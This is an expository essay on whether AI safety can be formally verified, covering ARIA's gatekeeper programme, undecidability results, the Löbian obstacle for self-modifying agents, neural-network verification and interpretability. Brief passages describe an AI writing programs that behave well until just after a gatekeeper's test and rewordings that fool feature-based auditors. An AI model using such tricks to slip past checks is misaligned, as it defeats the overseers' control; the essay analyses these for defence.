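Hatfield-Dodds said that he would love to see a demonstration project. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had started one in mid-2024, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its director. Its teams were to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other systems' actions against a world model and a specification. They would then use it for tasks such as balancing energy networks and planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

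In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million in funding, shortly before applications closed. The money was meant for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay for. The programme would spend more on mathematical tools that any AI system could use. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

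ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for uses that combine software with physical systems, and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a further reason. The programme had aimed to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says events have disproved.

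Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains a technical advisor, as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's main aim has therefore shifted from changing how the world deploys powerful AI to making society more resilient. It plans to do this by letting large numbers of AI agents write and verify software while people check the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

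ARIA did not cite the difficulty of world models as a reason for changing its plan, so the change does not show that the critics were right. The work has moved to an area where they had the fewest objections, because the model of a firewall mostly describes machines that engineers designed. The harder modelling has not stopped. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are looking for mathematical languages that can soundly over-approximate a wide range of domains. One of the earlier application teams interviewed more than 80 professionals to model the supply chains that deliver medicines. As the tools improve, Ammann also wants to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices.

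For models of the climate, epidemics or whole economies, however, she expects that researchers may have to change what they verify "from correctness to consistency". A proof of consistency would show that the model's parts do not contradict one another, but the model could still predict the wrong effects.

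## What no checking procedure can decide

Even with a perfect world model and an exact specification of harm, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it ever violates the specification. This follows from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Verifiers don't need to check every possible program, however, so the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular AGI is safe, although some researchers conclude that it does.

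### Programs that may never stop

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no procedure gets this right for every program and input.

To see why, suppose a program H could decide whether any program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, G, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, G runs forever. If H outputs no, G stops. When G is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it stops, and stops if H outputs that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

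If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. But a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow, so running it can't prove that it never stops.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. Take a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and suppose that a program that does nothing lacks it. For any computation $M$, a programmer can write a program that silently runs $M$ and then, if $M$ stops, behaves like some program $q$ that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when $M$ stops, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program has the property would solve the halting problem. If a program that does nothing has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. The theorem applies only to behaviour, so it is still possible to check properties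 of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

### A program that solves a puzzle and then does harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) was the first well-known application of these results to superintelligence. It describes a program that runs a computation in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then harms people only if the computation finishes. Deciding whether the program is harmful therefore means deciding whether the computation finishes, and no procedure can do that correctly in every case.

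*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that is forbidden to open a safe. The program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and looks for two prime numbers that add up to each. If it finds an even number with no such pair, it opens the safe. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists. If he was right, the program never opens the safe. Nobody has found an exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but the paper, from November 2026, describes the conjecture as open. So nobody can currently certify the program, even though it is only a few lines long and easy to understand.

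New mathematics can settle such cases one at a time. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's model proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture in September: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (The number 8 has three, since it is $2 \times 2 \times 2$.) Consider a program that opens the safe only if it finds an exception to this statement. Nobody could have certified the program in August, but a machine-checked proof now shows that it will never open the safe. Undecidability means that no single method settles every case, but any particular case may still have a proof.

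Alfonseca and colleagues conclude more broadly that nobody can compute whether to let a superintelligent machine act. They assume that such a machine can run any program and takes in data as complex as the state of the world. But a laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, so their argument applies to laptops too. It shows that no checker can judge every program a laptop might run, though engineers can still verify a particular one.

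They also argue that even tiny programs can be very hard to predict. One program with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and when they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 others of that size would ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof in 2024, after decades of work by mathematicians.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program. They reply that this works for train scheduling but not for superintelligence, because people would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any computation and use it on problems such as epidemics and climate change. The argument about languages is weak, since programmers wrote the verified seL4 kernel in C, which can also express any computation. Their argument about the problems is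 stronger, but it concerns the difficulty of modelling the world, which would remain even if every program were easy to analyse.

### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and has no time limit, but it must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether any procedure could eventually confirm every program that obeys a rule and never one that breaks it, and whether any procedure could eventually identify every program that breaks the rule and never one that obeys it.

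| Rule | Can one procedure confirm every violation? | Can one procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first $T$ steps | Yes | Yes, but the check can take about $T$ steps |

The gatekeeper can confirm a violation of the first rule by running the program until the safe opens. But no procedure can confirm compliance for every safe program, because it could also be used to identify every computation that never stops, which is impossible.

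With confidentiality, even a violation can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is A. If the secret is B, it first runs a long computation and publishes the 0 only if that computation finishes. If the computation never finishes, the program publishes the 0 only when the secret is A, so it leaks the secret. But watching the program run can never prove the leak, because the 0 might still appear later when the secret is B.

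The third rule requires an answer to every request, and no finite record covers them all. For example, a program might answer request number $n$ only if some computation is still running after $n$ steps. If the computation stops at step one million, the program answers about the first million requests and none after that. Failures are no easier to confirm, since an unanswered request may still get an answer later.

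In general, evidence can confirm that a program complies with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record can establish compliance regardless of what the program does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can. For example, a finite record can confirm that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never leaks a secret". This advice is useful for audits, but most of what people want from a safety guarantee is assurance that the system will never do certain things.

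Adding more rules for approving programs still leaves some safe programs unapproved. For any set of rules that approves only safe programs, someone can write a program that searches for its own approval and opens the safe if it finds it. The rules can't approve this program, because it would then open the safe, so it searches forever and is safe. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple checkers. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker, so a longer set of rules still misses a program slightly longer than itself.

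### The price of a time limit

Real programs don't run forever, and a time limit makes the question answerable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox with a simulated safe.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program for the whole step limit. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns "safe" with steps to spare, the program executes the forbidden instruction. If it returns "unsafe", the program does nothing. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran each program for the whole limit was right. One that stopped halfway was wrong every time. One that searched the code for the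 forbidden instruction was also wrong every time, because it rejected programs that turned out to be harmless.

The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it is repeating itself and will never open it. But with only 300 bits, $2^m$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker that is always right about such programs also needs roughly as much memory as they do.

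### How often random programs cause trouble

These theorems describe the worst case. To see how often it arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, tests of 8, 16 and 32 steps missed 30.2%, 2.9% and 0.2% respectively. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

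Longer tests stopped helping for confidentiality. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. In the longest tests, all the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one copy was always ahead of the other when the test ended.

The results suggest that ordinary programs rarely hide a violation for long. But they leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, which are the most likely to be difficult. An AI system also doesn't write programs at random, and it can get one past the gatekeeper by writing it to behave well until just after the test. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps, and would have done so whether or not the conjecture is true.

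### What a trusted system cannot say

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove the related theorem that no AI system can be all three of accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. An earlier version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, used the word "safe" for "accurate", although the property has nothing to do with harm.

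The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what the system predicts. In the simplest version, the program uses the system to predict whether the program itself will stop. If the system predicts that it will, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system can't predict that the program will stop, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

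The result depends largely on its definition of human-level reasoning, which a system fails if it misses a single problem, even one built specifically to defeat it. Another system that trusts the first can solve that problem but will miss some other one. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions could still be useful in practice and that their result doesn't rule them out. A system that never gives a false answer but leaves a few contrived questions unanswered would be extremely valuable.

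### Whether safe networks have zero volume

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much more sweeping claim. One of its theorems states that safe neural networks have "measure zero" among all networks of a given design. Each network is defined by a long list of numbers, its weights, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. If so, a network picked at random would have no chance of being safe, and Yao concludes that training would almost never find a safe one either.

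The proof doesn't establish this. In it, a network counts as safe if its safety margin, a measure of how far it is from unsafe behaviour, is at least some threshold. The proof is also correct that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so any network whose margin is above the threshold has safe neighbours in every direction. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, a network's margin is 0.3, and moving the weights changes the margin by at most twice the distance moved. Every network within a distance of 0.1 then has a margin of at least 0.1 and is safe. Those networks fill a ball of positive volume.

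Yao argues that some change to the weights always pushes the margin below the threshold. Such a change may exist, but it has to be large enough to use up the spare margin, and the proof needs one that is arbitrarily small. Even an unsafe network very close by wouldn't complete the proof, because a set can have unsafe points near it and still have volume. The conclusion would hold for a rule that requires an output of exactly some value, such as 0.5, but not for one that allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

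Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the idea that safe policies have no volume in the space of possible policies. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 0.372% (about 186) had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold. Such policies are rare, but if they had no volume, a random sample would be expected to contain none. Training also searches for good behaviour, so it can find policies that random sampling would almost never find.

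Another of Yao's theorems is sound but limited. It concerns a policy that reads $m$ yes-or-no inputs and acts safely whenever some logical formula is true. Proving the policy safe means proving that the formula is true for every combination of inputs, and for the hardest formulas every known method takes time that grows exponentially with $m$. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

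The theorem covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$, a bound that is less than one in a billion at 30 inputs and shrinks as the system becomes more complex. At 100 inputs, a tolerance of one in a billion is far outside the theorem's range. Yao expects society to demand about that rate from powerful AI, but says that it falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. By the $3/n$ rule, three billion random trials without a failure would be enough to support that rate at 100 inputs, provided that users send the same mix of inputs as the trials. Yao replies that a powerful system, or someone attacking it, will search for the rare input that causes a failure. This is a good reason to want a proof instead of a random test, but it doesn't show that a proof is impossible.

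### Sound checkers that reject some safe programs

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program, and complete if it approves every safe one. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete. Soundness alone is easy, since a checker that rejects everything is sound.

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, therefore gives up completeness. He argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it will end, and can write that reason down for a checker to confirm. The checker can then reject any program that lacks a proof.

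This answers the claim that undecidability makes guarantees impossible, and one of Pérez-Acle's own theorems agrees with it. Let $P$ be the set of programs that obey the rule, and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set $A$, whose members it can recognise, such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The checker then admits every program it must admit and rejects every program it must refuse. Suppose an office needs an assistant to write programs that add up spreadsheet columns. The list $A$ could consist of programs that go through the rows once, use only arithmetic and print a number. A checker can recognise these programs from their text, and none of them can open a safe. Similarly, the Linux kernel admits only extension programs that it can prove safe.

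How many safe programs a list leaves out depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle worked out every answer exactly for machines with only a few states. The simplest safe list, which admits only machines where the forbidden act appears nowhere, included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods do much better on easy programs. Pérez-Acle tested sound methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and they settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases. Excluding the Goldbach program and others like it would make little difference to an ordinary office.

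An AGI is harder to accommodate, because $O$ must include programs for tasks that nobody has described yet. If customers expect the AGI to admit every safe program, $O$ equals $P$ and no such list exists. Somebody therefore has to decide which safe programs to exclude before knowing what customers will ask for.

Proving that a system is safe becomes difficult when the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger a dangerous act. A machine that has no means of doing harm can search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture indefinitely and still be safe. But suppose an assistant pays an invoice whenever a supplier's script returns "approved". To guarantee that the assistant never pays a false invoice, a checker has to prove that the script never approves one, reject the script, or stop the script from deciding what gets paid. A sound checker therefore restricts the computations a system may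 use or the acts they may trigger, but a general system is valuable partly because it can combine the two freely.

The checker also needs a way to tell which acts are dangerous. In Pérez-Acle's theorems, the forbidden act is a single instruction, which the paper says is not a model of harm.

Another way to restrict the system is to guarantee that it always stops. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita attributes this proposal to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for AGI designs that always halt and work with finite inputs. Gumbau Mezquita replies that, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no procedure can decide whether a property holds on *all* finite machines, however large. But a company needs a guarantee only for the machines it builds, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure exists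 for any one of them. The remaining obstacle is the time the procedure takes, which can also make large neural networks impossible to verify in practice, even though they produce each word in a fixed number of steps.

### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

Before installing a new version of itself, a system that can rewrite itself would also have to establish that the new version will be safe, including in situations that neither version has met yet. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some condition, such as being safe, and asked when one such agent could approve another.

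The obstacle comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Let $T$ be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write $T \vdash X$ if $T$ proves the statement $X$. In the form given by *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem says that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \big(\text{Prov}(X) \to X\big), \text{ then } T \vdash X,$$

where $\text{Prov}(X)$ means that $X$ has a proof in $T$. It sounds harmless for $T$ to prove "if I can prove $X$, then $X$ is true". Löb's theorem shows that $T$ can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

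Suppose an agent uses $T$ and wants to install a successor that also uses $T$. The successor will perform an action $b$ only after proving "$b$ is safe". To approve the successor, the first agent has to prove in $T$, for every $b$, that if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe" then $b$ is safe. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that every action is safe, including releasing a poison. So either the agent can't approve its successor this way, or its proofs of safety are worthless.

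The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ add the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ and $T_3$ continue in the same way. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, and so on. After three replacements, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve a successor as strong as itself. Starting at a higher level allows more replacements, but each one still lowers the level by one, so a system meant to improve itself would be able to prove less each time.

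Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from their paper, each an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. But too much trust is also dangerous. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes agents that must make sure a button is eventually pressed. If every agent fully trusts its successor to make sure of this, each can leave the job to the next, and none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares offer only partial solutions.

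More familiar models of reasoning have a similar problem. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely, become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. The paper constructs two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

It is unclear how much this matters for real systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded through statistical learning, not logic, and that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes. This is a fair objection to modeling an agent as acting only on proofs, since current AI doesn't work that way.

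Developers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the system. The checker examines each new version, or each action, and never has to prove that its own logic is sound. People trust that logic for other reasons, as they do when they accept any mathematical proof. The drawback is that the system can't be allowed to replace the checker or the axioms behind it. *Paradoxes of rational agency* likewise mentions limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Most of a system could still improve under such a limit, but the rules for what counts as a proof would stay fixed.

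### Whether a verified property lasts

In a June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no limit of this kind can solve the problem for a general system. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that takes the current program $x$ and produces the next one, $\Phi(x)$, and then asks whether each update preserves a property such as safety, meaning that the new program has the property if and only if the current one does.

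The main theorem is that, for a large class of update rules, no procedure can answer this question for every program. The proof, which is correct, applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update makes no difference to whether the program is safe". Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no procedure can decide whether the next program will be safe, even if people know that the current one is. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety, and such a system is no longer general.

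That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. An update rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe one satisfies all the theorem's conditions. It is impossible to decide in general whether this update changes whether a program is safe, because that depends on whether the current program is safe. But if people already know that the current program is safe, the question is trivial, because the updated program is always unsafe. The update rule in the paper's own example also always produces an unsafe program. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the updated program gives an answer for at most one.

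At least some ways of updating a system make its future safety undecidable, even when the current version is known to be safe. Suppose the current program does nothing, though it contains a description of a puzzle, and the update replaces it with a program that tries to solve the puzzle and opens the safe if it succeeds. The current program is safe, but no procedure can decide, for every puzzle, whether the updated program will be.

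Developers don't have to use those ways. Suppose version 1 of a program answers every question with 1, version 2 with 2, and so on, and no version contains an instruction to open the safe. The program's behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that every version is safe. A more useful system could install an update only after a fixed, sound checker has confirmed a proof that the new version is safe and keeps the same rule for later updates. If the first version is safe, every later one is too, by induction.

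Gumbau Mezquita raises two further objections to arrangements like this. The first is that checking takes time, so a system that uses each new version immediately will act before anyone has checked it. That is true, and the remedy is to wait, which could be expensive for a company whose competitors don't. The second is that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, which would then need its own supervisor. But if the AGI has to supply a proof with each update, a small proof checker can supervise it.

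The paper also shows that a changing system can pass every test in an endless series while always failing on some input outside the current test. This theorem applies to verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the code can reason about all inputs at once, as Claude did in its proofs about every file under 64 MB.

These replies require every update to come with a proof. Programmers and code-writing AI systems can increasingly supply one for ordinary code. But developers change today's AI models mainly by training them further, which adjusts billions of weights at once and produces no argument that the new version is as safe as the old one.

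## Checking the trained network instead of its effects

Training produces no argument that a network is safe, but developers can look for one afterwards by analysing the finished network. Some researchers work out which outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs. Others try to tell from the network's internals what the system is aiming at. The second approach would matter more for an AGI, because nobody can list its good outputs in advance.

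### Searching for a counterexample

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of earlier values, keeps the result if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. To verify a network $N$, an engineer chooses a region of inputs $X$ and a set of permitted outputs $Y$, and asks whether

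$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The tool looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it finds one, the engineer can examine that failure. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in $X$, including those that no test would have tried.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and computes $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second term is zero, and if $x$ is negative, the first term is zero. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which completes the proof. The quick calculation fell short because it allowed both terms to be 1 at the same time, which no input can cause.

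Each unit may need a split like this, so a network with $n$ units can require up to $2^n$ cases.

### Advice for avoiding a collision

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of search to ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes and were exploring replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes in the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

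With 300 units there could be $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting into cases only when necessary, since settling a few units often settles the rest.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
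| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

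The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample in the last row exposed an error where the network disagreed with the original table, and the network's developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row came from a fault in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and people who reviewed this behaviour judged it acceptable. They could make that judgement because each counterexample was a single encounter between two aircraft.

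Even these proofs cover only the network's advice, not whether aircraft collide. To show that a drone following the advice stays safe, Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of how aircraft move.

They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input is 0 for false or 1 for true. A unit that computes $\max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ outputs 0 if at least one of its three inputs is true, and 1 if all are false. With one unit for each condition in the puzzle, the outputs add up to zero exactly when the inputs solve it. A tool that could always verify networks quickly could therefore also solve every such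 puzzle quickly. NP-completeness is a milder obstacle than undecidability, since a verification tool could always get an answer if it ran for long enough.

### The largest networks that tools can verify

Researchers have made these searches far faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that competed in July. Some of the ACAS Xu properties originally took days to check. In the competition, each had a limit of about two minutes, and three tools settled all 186 cases. These are some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

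| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The properties require the network to keep giving particular pictures the same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. The proofs don't show that the label was right or that the network would handle a new picture well.

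A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, with two or three layers, and each colour value could change only by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Even so, the winner left 77 of the 200 cases unsettled. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The organisers had also removed the cases that a simple method could prove, so the failure rate is for hard examples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the test had too few cases with a known counterexample to reliably expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

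Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as already happens with ordinary software. AI may speed up this field too. Vibecheck's developers built their tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool, which came second, settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and none of its answers were wrong.

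Researchers are beginning to apply these methods to language models, though only old and small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would still predict the same next word after small changes to the numbers that represent its input. The changes reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest replacement word, so each check covers no sentence other than the original. Part of the guarantee also relies on sampling with a safety margin rather than proof, although a search through 450 combinations of input and size of change, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, found no counterexample.

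### No region of outputs for "harmful"

Even with faster tools, an engineer would still have to decide which property to verify. The properties checked for the competition's sentence classifiers are far from statements about harm. One classifier recognises people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The test's designers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, and drew the smallest box that contained all of their points. The classifier passes if it gives every point in the box the right label.

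The tools settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them the box contained a point with the wrong label. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. A good paraphrase that nobody generated may also lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the larger model that turns sentences into points.

For a full language model, the input region would have to include every conversation that could lead to harm, and the permitted outputs would have to exclude every harmful reply. But whether a reply is harmful can depend on facts that appear in neither the conversation nor the reply, as with a command to delete a folder. "The supplier has changed its bank account, so please pay the new one" is a routine message unless the claim is false, in which case it is fraud. Even a verifier that examined every weight perfectly could not distinguish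 the two cases unless the network contained the relevant information.

An engineer could train a second network to label harmful replies and then try to prove that the first network never produces a reply with that label. This gives the verifier an exact property to prove, but a harmful reply that the second network failed to label would still satisfy it. Results from the sentence classifiers suggest that such mistakes are common even in a network with one small hidden layer.

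### What it would take to verify an aim

To address this problem, Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed verifying what a system is trying to do. To verify this by examining the network itself, researchers would have to find the part that represents the system's aim and show that this part controls the system's actions, even in situations nobody has tested. The undecidability results rule out a method that works on every possible program, but researchers only need one that works on the networks they build.

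Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. It usually produces explanations, such as "this component looks for repeated names", and people can believe a false explanation because it fits the examples they checked. One way to test an explanation is to use it in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) does this for small one-layer transformers that read several numbers and output the largest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation makes the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the network's real accuracy.

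Suppose a network reads four numbers between 0 and 63. Without an explanation of how the network works, the verifier can run it on all $64^4$ lists, about 16.8 million. Now suppose researchers think the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier can check that the network favours the larger number in each of the 2,016 pairs, and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If the margins are wide enough to outweigh everything the explanation leaves out, about 2,000 checks replace 16.8 million runs. If the explanation is wrong, the margins will be too small and the proof will fail.

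Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. Their main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors that the explanation does not account for. Suppose an explanation covers 100 parts of a network and leaves an error of up to 0.01 in each. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1, and that may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, which might work on larger networks but would not give a guarantee.

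The task also had an exact right answer. Even a perfect, compact proof that an AGI has a particular aim would need a formal statement of that aim, and "avoids harming people" is no easier to state formally as an aim than as a rule about effects.

### Reading the internals of a language model

Individual units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so their activity is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the same activity with features that people can label, such as "bridges" or "requests for medical advice". A safety auditor could read these features to find out what the model is processing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how much the features change when a request is reworded. In one example, a request activates features about cultivating a pathogen. Replacing a word with a synonym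 makes features about workplace culture the strongest, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording the text, in five families of models with up to about two billion parameters. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing a single word could leave only eight or nine of the 20 features in place, and a full paraphrase could leave about two. Another GPT-2 tool kept about 16 after a single replacement, the highest result for that test, and about 11 after a full paraphrase.

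Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's feature network to make it easier to verify, which cut the proven limit on the error in its description by about 90%. But there were still only two or three of the top 20 features that they could prove would survive every rewording in the region. Part of the reason may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. If the model's computation changes, a faithful description should change too. Their verifier also works on only one layer at a time, because it does not yet scale to a complete language model.

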